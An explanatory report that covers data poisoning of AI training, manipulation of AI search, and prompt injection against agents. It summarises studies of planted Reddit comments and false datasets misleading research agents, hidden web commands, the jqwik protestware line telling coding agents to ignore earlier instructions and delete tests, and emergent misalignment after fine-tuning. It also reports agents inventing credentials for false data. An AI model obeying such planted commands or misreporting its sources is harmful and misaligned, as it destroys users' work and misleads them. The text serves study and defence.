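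If the 14 known Poison Fountain documents that Common Crawl stored in the first half of 2026 averaged 2,500 tokens, they would make up about one token in 430 million in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Copies on volunteers' websites would add an unknown amount. Poison would have to fill 150 billion tokens to make up even 1 per cent of the run. For a skill that relies on only a hundredth of the corpus, 1 per cent of the relevant text would still be 1.5 billion tokens.

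### Do AI companies still depend on web pages?

Some critics of Poison Fountain think it targets a stage of training that no longer matters much. One Hacker News commenter argued that most recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Another replied that developers still have to train on recent text to keep a model's knowledge current, so poisoned text could still reach the model. A third said that the large companies test how new data affects performance before using it. All three were anonymous, and the companies don't publish enough about their training data to settle the argument.

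Reinforcement learning probably makes broad damage to a model's programming ability less likely to last. If a program subtracts the altitude when it should add it, it will fail a test, and training can then discourage the error. But training wouldn't correct a backdoor this way unless the trigger happened to appear in one of the tasks. There is also no simple test for a preference for one car maker over another.

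Licensing data also reduces exposure to poison, especially when the data comes directly from a publisher's archive. It helps less when a company licenses a forum's posts, because the false posts are included.

Synthetic data, which AI models write or rewrite, has a more varied effect. In the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, most gibberish and triggers disappeared but many false claims remained. When the researchers paired a trigger with answers to harmful requests, the answers' content survived in 70 per cent of documents, but the trigger usually didn't. Rewriting would therefore often break the link between trigger and answer that a backdoor needs, while leaving the harmful text in the corpus.

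### Has protest poisoning made a released model worse?

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned the models themselves. It would be much harder to show that protesters had damaged a commercial model. Halder and colleagues could measure damage because they trained a clean version of each model for comparison. Outsiders have no clean version of a company's model and can't inspect its training data, so they would struggle to tell whether a bad score came from poison or from an unrelated mistake by the developer.

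Improvement doesn't settle the question either, because a model that outperforms all its predecessors might still have been slightly better without the poison. In January 2026, a Hacker News commenter disputed claims that AI models were getting worse, citing Claude Opus 4.5, which they considered much better at programming than earlier models. But Anthropic had released that model before Poison Fountain began, so it could hardly have shown the project's effects.

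In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) looked for real cases of a different danger, in which someone hides a dormant instruction in widely used agents and later activates it to cause coordinated destruction. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case with every step. He did not examine whether protest material had made ordinary models less capable.

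## Can protesters change what AI search says?

Protesters can change what AI search says, at least for a short time and on questions that few other pages answer. In June 2026, people who typed certain questions into DuckDuckGo could read the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Nobody has shown that protesters made a released model worse.

### Why search is an easier target than training

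A search assistant can repeat a page's claims as soon as it finds the page, whereas an online comment rarely gets into a training corpus and, if it does, can't affect a model until months later. Search engines consider a site's reputation but don't check whether a page is true, and there may be no reputable page on an unusual enough question.

Harold Triedman, a researcher at Cornell Tech in New York, explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many AI search systems use similarity to the question's wording as a stand-in for accuracy. So someone who wants to influence an answer can find out what people ask and write a comment in much the same words. Triedman's colleague Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that the models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same".

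Repetition can also make a false story look reliable. Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, points out that ten pages with the same false story may all trace back to one source. An assistant that counts pages without checking where the story came from could mistake the copies for confirmation.

Members of r/poisonai try to mislead AI search, but a post can also mislead it by accident. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, suggested adding an eighth of a cup of glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke, written before AI search existed. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* covers the incident.

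### How the rabies story reached DuckDuckGo

Futurism, which broke the story, found dozens of posts on r/poisonai mourning JD Vance's made-up death from rabies. Someone had also made a fake social media post in which Trump paid tribute to him.

The assistant cited WKNA49 rather than any of these posts. WKNA49 looks like the website of a local broadcaster in West Virginia, and it had published the story as news. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), the site appears to run largely on AI and had taken the story from the forum. It isn't clear whether anyone from the forum was involved. In the site's version, Vance bit Trump on purpose because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had advised that rabies could give people "superpowers".

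Futurism's screenshot shows the answer to the search "when did trump die of rabies". It gave the date of death as 7 June 2026 and described Vance's part in the story and the treatments Kennedy had supposedly recommended. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that these answers always link to one or two sources. This answer linked to two, but the second was an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it didn't mention Trump. A user who saw only the links might have thought that a national broadcaster had confirmed the story.

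The wording of the search matters a lot. Thousands of reliable pages discuss Trump's health, but hardly any discuss his death from rabies, because it never happened. The question assumed that he had died and asked only for the date, so a page that gave a date looked highly relevant. The screenshot doesn't show what the assistant would have told someone who asked whether Trump was alive. People who searched for the rabies story had probably already heard it, though some may have been checking whether it was true.

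Accounts of the case disagree about what went wrong. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated explanation, attributes the answer partly to poisoned training data. Ferdinand says there is no evidence that anyone changed the model, and the timing supports this. DuckDuckGo was using models already on the market, whose training is very unlikely to have included an invented death dated 7 June. Dellinger partly blames the AI for making false connections between sources. That seems right about the ABC News link, although the claim itself came from the false article.

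It is uncertain how long the error lasted, because nobody seems to have recorded when the false answer first appeared or exactly when DuckDuckGo removed it. The first press reports date from 25 June. If WKNA49 published its article no earlier than the death it described, the answer had been up for at most 18 days by then, and possibly for much less. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said it also planned to update the assistant, according to the AI Incident Database.

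The prank was particularly awkward for DuckDuckGo because the company had been trying to attract people who dislike AI. Earlier that month, as Dellinger notes, it had launched a browser extension that promoted its "No AI" search, and it had recently reported a 30 per cent rise in installations of its app.

### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist who invented the hot-dog rankings, had shown in February 2026 that one person could do this without a forum of 45,000 people. He based his ranking on a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that doesn't exist and put himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

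Germain reports, in an account Schneier quotes, that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews all repeated the claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude did not. The systems had access to much the same web, so differences in how they choose or judge sources evidently matter. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious.

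After the press covered the false page, a commenter on Schneier's blog asked another chatbot, Grok, about the championship and posted its reply, which described the article as deliberately fake and referred to the coverage. This is only one anonymous report, but it shows how publicity from a successful stunt can help correct the false claim. Once journalists write about the claim, searches for it also return their articles.

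Germain was more worried about claims that nobody would investigate. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes finding answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the product's maker had put online, and financial advice that came from sponsored content. Experts told him that people are more likely to believe such material when an AI company presents it as an answer than when a search engine links to it.

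### How often does a planted comment work?

Press reports can't show how often this works, because successful pranks get into the news and failed ones usually go unnoticed. Researchers had already been measuring similar attacks. PoisonedRAG, by Wei Zou and colleagues, was an influential early study of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that software retrieves for it. They showed that a few malicious documents in a collection could make a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a specific question. But they assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection, which is often unrealistic for a private database.

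On the open web, anyone can add a comment to a page that AI systems already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how such comments affect deep-research agents, which run many searches for a single question and then write a long report with citations. (This Zhang is not the one who led the study of protest tools.)

The researchers ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups on subjects such as cancelling an internet contract, antivirus software, cryptocurrency, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. They chose subjects where people often rely on strangers' advice and a dishonest seller could make money, so the results don't apply to web searches in general.

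User-generated content, such as Reddit threads and YouTube pages, made up 17 to 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The agents often found the same page for differently worded questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can therefore influence the answers to a whole group of questions with one comment on a frequently retrieved page, without having to guess exactly what a user will ask.

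The researchers used software to change Google's search results before they reached each agent, and posted nothing online. When the results included a chosen page, the software added a short recommendation for something that didn't exist. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged. In the main test, they chose one page for each subject and added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract shown with a search result.

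| One page altered, about 13 words added | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the added text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the item, counting only runs that retrieved the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cited the text, but those figures match the last row of the table. They show how often a report named the invented item once the agent had retrieved the text. Over all runs, the share is the product of two probabilities:

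P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named | retrieved)

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307. Reports named an invented item only when the agent had retrieved the text. When the researchers altered three pages for each subject, the share of reports naming the item rose to between 33 and 46 per cent.

In one example, researchers added a sentence recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca to the snippet for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report listed it with real restaurants and called it "highly recommended", as if one stranger's opinion were a consensus.

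Results varied widely by subject. When the agents retrieved a recommendation for an invented roadside assistance company, STORM always repeated it and Co-STORM did so two-thirds of the time. When the recommendation was for an invented cryptocurrency, STORM never repeated it and the other two systems repeated it less than a third of the time. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight were also hard to attack, because the agents seldom found the same user-written page twice.

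The main test made the attack easier by putting the added text in the search snippet, because a real attacker can't choose which words a search engine displays. The added text also made up roughly a third of a typical snippet, which had about 25 words. So the researchers also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, which typically had about 1,000 words. The agents that retrieved this text named the invented item 30 to 53 per cent of the time, so the attack doesn't depend on controlling the snippet.

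The systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers also didn't test whether Reddit's moderators would have removed the comments before an agent found them.

The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without putting false information on the live web, which they considered unethical, but they did examine what those systems cited. User-generated content made up 12.1 per cent of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent (three out of 748) in OpenAI's equivalent. Developers can therefore choose whether their systems rely heavily on Reddit.

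### Can a search company filter it out?

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which removed every page their attack could alter. The average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent didn't search for replacements.

The researchers conclude that blocking lowers the quality of the reports, but the average grade given by a model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. They argue that such grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and hardly reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, since someone trying to cancel a difficult contract may learn more from customers who have managed it than from the company's website. But the study doesn't measure how much users would miss these accounts.

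Blocking those eight sites would not have stopped the two best-known pranks, because DuckDuckGo's assistant cited what looked like a local news site and Germain used his own website. A blocklist of forums also doesn't help once someone has copied a forum's joke to a site that isn't on the list.

A company could instead look for signs of tampering in each piece of text. The researchers tried three automatic methods that measure how predictable the wording is, because such methods easily catch the garbled text used in some older attacks. The planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than what real people wrote, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would tend to remove honest comments and keep the planted ones. Even with the filter reversed, the best method scored only 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

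Checking the finished report didn't help detect the poisoning either. The researchers found that poisoned and clean reports on the same question were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same subject. This is expected when only one recommendation changes. A search company also wouldn't normally have a clean version for comparison.

A language model could also judge text before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 per cent if it covered only user-generated content, and by 33 to 61 per cent if it covered everything. They didn't report how many planted comments such a judge would catch. Their results show that filters that need little computation fail, but not whether a capable model that checked claims against other sources would do better.

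### Sellers use the same opening

Marketers have a stronger financial reason than protesters to change what AI search says, and they were doing it before the Cornell Tech researchers published their results. By the end of May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers had seen so much promotion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy that they banned new posts about both. Koebler reports that they blamed companies using the forum for "AEO", or answer-engine optimisation, which means writing material so that AI systems will repeat it.

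One example a moderator gave 404 Media looked like an ordinary request for help. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other accounts replied, the person added a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. The moderator believed the app's creators had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread.

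Reports like this led Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov to run another simulation, using 460 questions adapted from forums about supplements and similar substances. They altered one page at a time to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the added text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and named the compound in 10 per cent of its reports. This rate is lower than in the main test, but a seller may need only a few customers. People who follow the advice, or whose AI agents place the order, could take something harmful.

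Moderators can't easily tell an honest recommendation from a planted one. Zhang points out that they can't forbid people to praise a restaurant just because a language model might read the comment. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human is behind them. This check may reduce posting by bots, but it won't stop a person paid to write recommendations by hand.

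### Publicity and correction

The rabies answer is a success for r/poisonai, but it doesn't show that the forum's members can choose what AI search says about a subject many people are asking about. The known example depended on a question that already contained the falsehood and a website that reported the joke as news.

An operator can quickly correct an error like this once it knows about it. It has good reasons to, since such answers are embarrassing and a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI Overviews. Fixing the general weakness is much harder, because someone can publish the next false story on a different site. DuckDuckGo hasn't publicly explained in detail what its planned updates would change.

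Protesters also make the operator's work easier because they need people to notice the false answer. Once people do, the operator removes it and journalists publish pages that contradict it. Sellers benefit only while nobody notices. Any user could check that Trump was alive, but someone looking for dinner in Austin has little reason to doubt that Sol Azteca exists until they try to find it.

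## What can poisoned content make an agent do?

If an AI recommends a restaurant that doesn't exist, a person reading the recommendation will probably discover the error before the meal. But if a dishonest business has also set up a booking page for the restaurant, an agent told to reserve a table might pay the deposit before its user has checked anything.

An agent can act on a false page before anyone has read the page. It can carry the error into later steps, where it looks like part of the agent's finished work, and save it for future tasks. The user can't always reverse what the agent has done. Most of the loss falls on the user, who may never have heard of the protest, and little of it on the company that made the model.

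An agent reads web pages and whatever its tools return. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of threats to agents, count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside services.

Poisoned content can cause harm through an agent in two ways. The agent may rely on something false, such as an invented statistic or faulty code, or it may obey an instruction that a stranger left for it.

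### How one faulty function could do damage

Suppose a small online shop asks a coding agent to move its customers' phone numbers from an old database to a new one. This example is invented, but the error in it resembles one that researchers found in Poison Fountain's output.

1. The agent searches for a way to handle customers who have no phone number. It opens a page that looks like technical documentation but comes from a protest project. The sample code on the page saves a blank when a number exists.
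2. The code runs without an error message and looks normal, so the agent copies it.
3. The agent writes a test, which checks only that the program has processed every customer. The test passes.
4. The shop's owner sees that the test has passed and lets the agent finish. The program blanks 4,000 phone numbers, and the agent then deletes the old database, as the owner had asked.
5. The agent saves a note describing the function as the shop's usual way to move customer records. A month later, it uses the function again for email addresses.

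Human programmers could make all of these mistakes, and they have copied bad code from websites for decades. But an agent works faster, and its user may not read the code. Each step after the first makes the error harder to trace to the page it came from.

The expected harm from one task is a product:

expected harm = P(read) × P(rely | read) × P(not caught | relied) × loss

To illustrate, suppose an agent opens a page like this in one task out of 10,000. It relies on the faulty code 30 per cent of the time, nobody catches the error in 20 per cent of those cases, and the average loss is $5,000. None of these figures is a measurement. They give

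0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $0.03

An average loss of three cents per task means that, over a million tasks, six users lose $5,000 each and everyone else loses nothing. If users stopped reviewing the work and 90 per cent of the errors got through, 27 users would lose $5,000 each.

The third factor is easy to underestimate because the model that copied the code often also writes the test and can repeat its mistake there. The loss depends mostly on what the user allows the agent to do and whether there is a backup.

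The first factor is probably small for existing protest tools. They mainly target crawlers, often through links that visitors can't see, whereas an agent usually opens search results for its task. An agent that reads a page's underlying code might still follow a hidden link. The study that traced Poison Fountain's output covered web archives and training filters, so it doesn't measure how often coding agents copy the project's code.

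### When the agent remembers

Taking down the faulty page wouldn't protect the shop, because the note in the last step would remain. When an agent saves a short summary of what it has learned, it may leave out the source. If it does, then in a later session it reads the summary alongside the user's real preferences and can't tell that the information in the summary came from a stranger.

An agent that reads poisoned content once can therefore cause several losses. If the shop's agent used the function in ten more tasks before anyone noticed, each of those tasks could go wrong. The owner would have to trace the missing data to the note, delete the note, and check all the work the agent had done in the meantime.

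Instructions can also persist in an agent's memory. A web page might contain a hidden request to remember a certain shop as the user's favourite. The request has no immediate effect, but when the user asks for new headphones weeks later, the agent goes to that shop first. Even a user who has to approve the purchase would see only a plausible shop and a price.

Attackers can also steal what an agent has stored in memory. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Injected instructions could make ChatGPT send a user's chat history and saved memories to an outsider.

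### False data for research agents

The best measurements of what happens when agents rely on false information come from scientific research. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether someone could change a scientist's conclusions by putting one false dataset online. They compare this to the tobacco industry's methods. A 1969 internal document at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. Companies that wanted to create doubt about research used to need ghostwriters and cooperative academics. With a false dataset, honest scientists could do this work unpaid and without knowing it, because their agents might find and analyse the data.

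The researchers gave research tasks to three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The tasks covered hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

For each topic, they made two false versions of a real dataset, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated an effect. For example, the real Philadelphia data ended in mid-2018, so they added invented traffic stops up to the end of 2024. In one version the rate at which police stopped Black drivers fell, and in the other it rose. Each false dataset came with a misleading description, but none contained hidden commands.

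One member of the team altered the data and another independently wrote the research requests, which didn't mention any dataset. The requests ranged from one neutral sentence to a detailed call for critical analysis. The team ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. The false data stayed in private repositories that looked public to the agents, so no outside scientist could download it by accident.

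The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.2 per cent of runs. In 49.6 per cent of all runs, or about 59 per cent of those in which they downloaded it, they used its false results without any warning about the data. In another 9.8 per cent of all runs, they included the false results with a caveat or some suspicion. They accepted contradictory and exaggerated versions about equally often. The 59 per cent rate of use without a warning is somewhat higher than the rate in the Cornell Tech study, where deep-research agents repeated a planted recommendation in 38 to 51 per cent of the cases in which they had retrieved it.

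The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 of the 450 runs. They blamed poor methods or reporting errors in 23 of those, and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four.

Asking for critical analysis reduced the share of runs that ended in a false conclusion, from 61.3 per cent with the simplest request to 26.7 per cent with the most critical one. This was mostly because the agents downloaded the dataset less often, or dropped it as unsuitable for the methods in the request. They didn't become reliably better at noticing the manipulation.

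Some agents said the false dataset had credentials it lacked. One described it as preregistered (meaning the researchers had published their plan before the study), although nothing in its description supported this. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited it, when the paper cited only the original. Agents that also found the genuine version didn't always correct the error. They sometimes criticised the genuine version, because the false one's description contained made-up complaints about it.

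Gemini used the false results without warning in 62.0 per cent of its runs, Claude in 55.3 per cent and Codex in 31.3 per cent. The rate varied about as much by topic, from 35.6 per cent for self-driving cars to 68.9 per cent for AI and motivation, a newer question on which the agents probably had weaker expectations.

### Checking where the data came from

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two remedies that any user can apply through written instructions. The first describes the agent as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second adds five checks on each dataset. The agent looks for credible papers that use the dataset, examines signs of popularity such as downloads, searches the numbers for anomalies, compares them with similar datasets, and considers whether someone may have manipulated them.

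The researchers tested both remedies, with 150 runs for each and 150 new runs with neither. Every run used the simplest request, which had produced the worst results before.

| Share of runs | No remedy | Scientist description | Description and five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results appeared in the statistics or conclusions | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
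| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the scientist description alone, agents still presented false results without a warning in 16.7 per cent of runs. With the five checks, they never did, as the 8.7 per cent in the table all came with a caveat or some suspicion. Disagreement with similar datasets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate the data as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. In three cases, the agents also advised against using a genuine dataset.

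The zero is encouraging, but the team hadn't designed its false data to pass these checks, and an attacker who knew about them could design data with them in mind. The checks also work best when an agent can compare what it reads with other sources. A coding agent can check a function against official documentation, but an agent asked about an obscure product may find nothing to compare.

The experiment may also have made the attack look easier than it would be on the open web. The researchers told the agents to search the four data repositories first, although in a spot check without that instruction, agents still looked for datasets. All the data were tables, and the topics were ones experts often disagree on. A language model graded the runs, and its grades agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 45 runs from the first experiment (Cohen's kappa of 0.80).

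Gyevnár and colleagues say no one has yet observed their scenario, and they weren't studying protesters. But a protester's false article or faulty code would reach an agent in much the same form, as a plausible document with no suspicious command.

### Instructions already on the web

Commands to AI systems are rare on the public web, and most are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such commands. After excluding tutorials and articles on the subject, they confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The true number is higher, because the search missed commands in other languages or unusual wordings, and any that websites show only to agents.

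Website operators had placed about 81 per cent of these instructions on their own sites, and less than 2 per cent came from comments and other visitor contributions. In AI search, by contrast, a stranger's comment on a popular page can be enough to change an answer.

The researchers found more instructions through two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and one instruction could have several:

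| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the system produce random numbers, nonsense or other useless output | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Expose the visitor as a bot | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Make the system run or repeat a destructive command | 157 |
| Reveal secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute many of these instructions to a conflict between website owners and automated data collection, since crawlers and scrapers are the main targets. Some are surely protest, but the researchers inferred the purposes from the wording, and a demand for random numbers could equally be a joke or a trap for bots. Just 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions, so the owners copied one another or used the same software.

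The instructions often stay up for a long time. About two-thirds of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. About 87 per cent of all the instructions were invisible to ordinary visitors.

The researchers tested 100 different hidden instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. Small models followed it in 4.2 per cent of trials, and commercial models such as OpenAI's in 0.6 per cent. The rate for small models was highest, at 8 per cent, when they received a page as plain text, which removes the clues that its owner had hidden a line. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

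Some of the rates are low only because long pages exceeded what some models could process, so those models produced no usable answer. The models also had no tools in this test. Getting random numbers instead of a summary is a nuisance, but the result doesn't show how often an agent would delete files it could access.

The false datasets worked far more often than these instructions. The studies used different models and tasks, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is what one would expect. A false dataset looks like any other dataset, and the scientist asked the agent to use data, while an order to print random numbers is obviously out of place on a page about something else.

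In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl that found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away. One website tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, a version of the crawler tarpit aimed at agents. Several others contained commands for AI assistants to delete all the files on their users' computers. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work and mostly looked like experiments or pranks. It found 32 per cent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but published no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

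### A software maintainer's protest

The clearest protest aimed at agents came from Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik, a free library for testing Java programs. Link considers generative AI unethical and believes a software project is entitled to oppose it. On 25 May 2026, he released version 1.10.0, which printed an extra line whenever someone ran their tests. The line was a command to ignore earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code (Nesbitt, 2026, *protestware for coding agents*). jqwik immediately erased the line from terminal screens, but the line stayed in saved logs and in the output that coding agents read.

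An agent has to read that output to fix a failing test, so it didn't need to visit a suspicious website or even search the web. The programmer had already chosen to trust the library, or had installed other software that depends on it.

Two days later, a Java developer named Ramon Batllet noticed the line in his logs after an automatic update. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), the original release notes didn't mention the hidden command, and Link disclosed it after people complained. He called it "openly communicated resistance". Anyone who read the source code could find the command in a function with an obvious name, but most people don't read the source of a routine update.

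The command doesn't seem to have destroyed anyone's work. In the one documented encounter, Claude Code pointed out the command the first time it ran the tests, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. TechSpot notes that a vulnerable agent could have followed the command and started deleting files. Those files would have included tests that users had written themselves. A programmer with a recent copy in version control, which stores earlier versions of files, could have restored them, but might have permanently lost newer work.

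Link objected to generative AI and its use in programming, but his protest put users at risk, as Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* points out in its summary of the press coverage. The protest also affected Link, who told Ars Technica that he was receiving threats from many sides and wouldn't comment further until he had spoken to a lawyer.

His next version, 1.10.1, replaced the command with a milder one, which forbids AI agents to use the library and directs them to ignore its test results. Snyk calls this non-destructive, and it is safer than a command to delete files. But an agent that ignored a failed test might report broken code as finished. In the earlier formula, this would raise the chance that nobody catches a mistake.

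Software maintainers had protested through their own packages before. In January 2022, new versions of two popular packages, colors and faker, went into infinite loops. Two months later, another package, node-ipc, began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Those packages did the damage themselves, whereas jqwik only printed a sentence, so any harm depended on how an agent responded. Nesbitt believes it was the first protest of this kind to aim its message at a program. He also notes that security scanners have little to detect in such a message, because they look for things like unexpected network connections and changes to files.

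Few other protests aimed directly at agents are well documented. Bailey planned to give any model that read his blog a long, pointless task, and some of the website owners in Khodayari's count probably had similar reasons. The jqwik case stands out because it has a named author, a stated cause and a command to destroy a user's work.

### What a more careful attacker can do

Claude Code's refusal shows that a capable agent can recognise a blunt command to delete files, but it is weak evidence that an agent would recognise instructions that someone has written and tested carefully. According to Willison, in the first half of August 2025 Rehberger published research on prompt injection in ten products and tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

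Developers have fixed many such flaws, but the weakness remains. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration in which text spread through a software library's source could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's code while checking the library for security problems. The models affected were as recent as Claude Opus 4.8. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

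Google found little sign that people planting instructions on public websites were using the more advanced methods from published research. It expects that to change as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate more of their work. Snyk argues that a malicious attacker would hide a destructive command from people the same way jqwik did. Such an attacker wouldn't explain the command in the user guide afterwards, and would probably target the programmer's passwords rather than their tests.

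## Can poison learned in training change how an agent behaves?

An agent's caution comes largely from its training. Claude Code presumably refused jqwik's command to delete files because Anthropic had trained its model to be wary of such commands. Poisoned training data might weaken that caution, or teach a model to do harm without being commanded to. Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models useless, but their data could conceivably make a model unsafe instead.

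Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. This effect, discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment, is the main reason to take seriously the possibility that poison learned in training could change how an agent behaves.

### From insecure code to praising Nazis

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant replied with insecure code, without mentioning the security hole. When asked about other subjects, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

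Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The security holes alone therefore didn't seem to cause the change. More likely, the model learned to act like an assistant who would secretly harm a user.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that was common to bad training data from four unrelated subjects and existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model they hadn't fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. The model had apparently learned to play a villain in pretraining, and the insecure code only brought the role out.

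The rates vary a lot between models and datasets. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's team saw the strongest effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports produced higher rates than insecure code.

Low rates of misaligned answers are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, fine-tuned models on harmless but odd data, including a set of scatological preferences, and judged 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers misaligned. An earlier team had reported 4.0 per cent after training on misaligned code. Some of the effect may therefore come from any unusual fine-tuning that disturbs a model's safety training.

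### Mixing in good data can hide the problem

Protesters' material would always be mixed with a lot of ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues tested milder dilution by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and helpful chat. They asked the models the same general questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of answers that were misaligned | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
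|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | Under 0.4% | Under 2.1% |
| Code-style answers, with 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-style answers, with 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A small amount of good data made the models look safe on plain questions, but they still behaved badly when a question resembled the training examples. Some misalignment of this kind appeared even when only 5 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, and some remained after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The teaching examples, which had seemed harmless in 2025, also made GPT-4.1 misbehave when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

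Coding agents work with code, so most of their tasks would contain the cue that brought out the bad behaviour. But the researchers asked the models conversational questions and gave them no tools, so they didn't measure what such a model would do to a user's files.

### Does it happen in pretraining?

Nobody appears to have shown that a small amount of insecure code in a pretraining corpus causes emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the original finding as an effect of further training a model that has already had safety training. A protester's web page would normally enter the training data much earlier, before the model has learned to be an assistant.

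Bad code probably affects a model differently in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the code appears as the assistant's own reply, so the model learns that it should behave that way. In pretraining, the same code appears among billions of pages by different authors, so the model learns that some people write code like that. Programmers have published insecure code for decades, and developers have trained models on plenty of it without producing assistants that praise Nazis.

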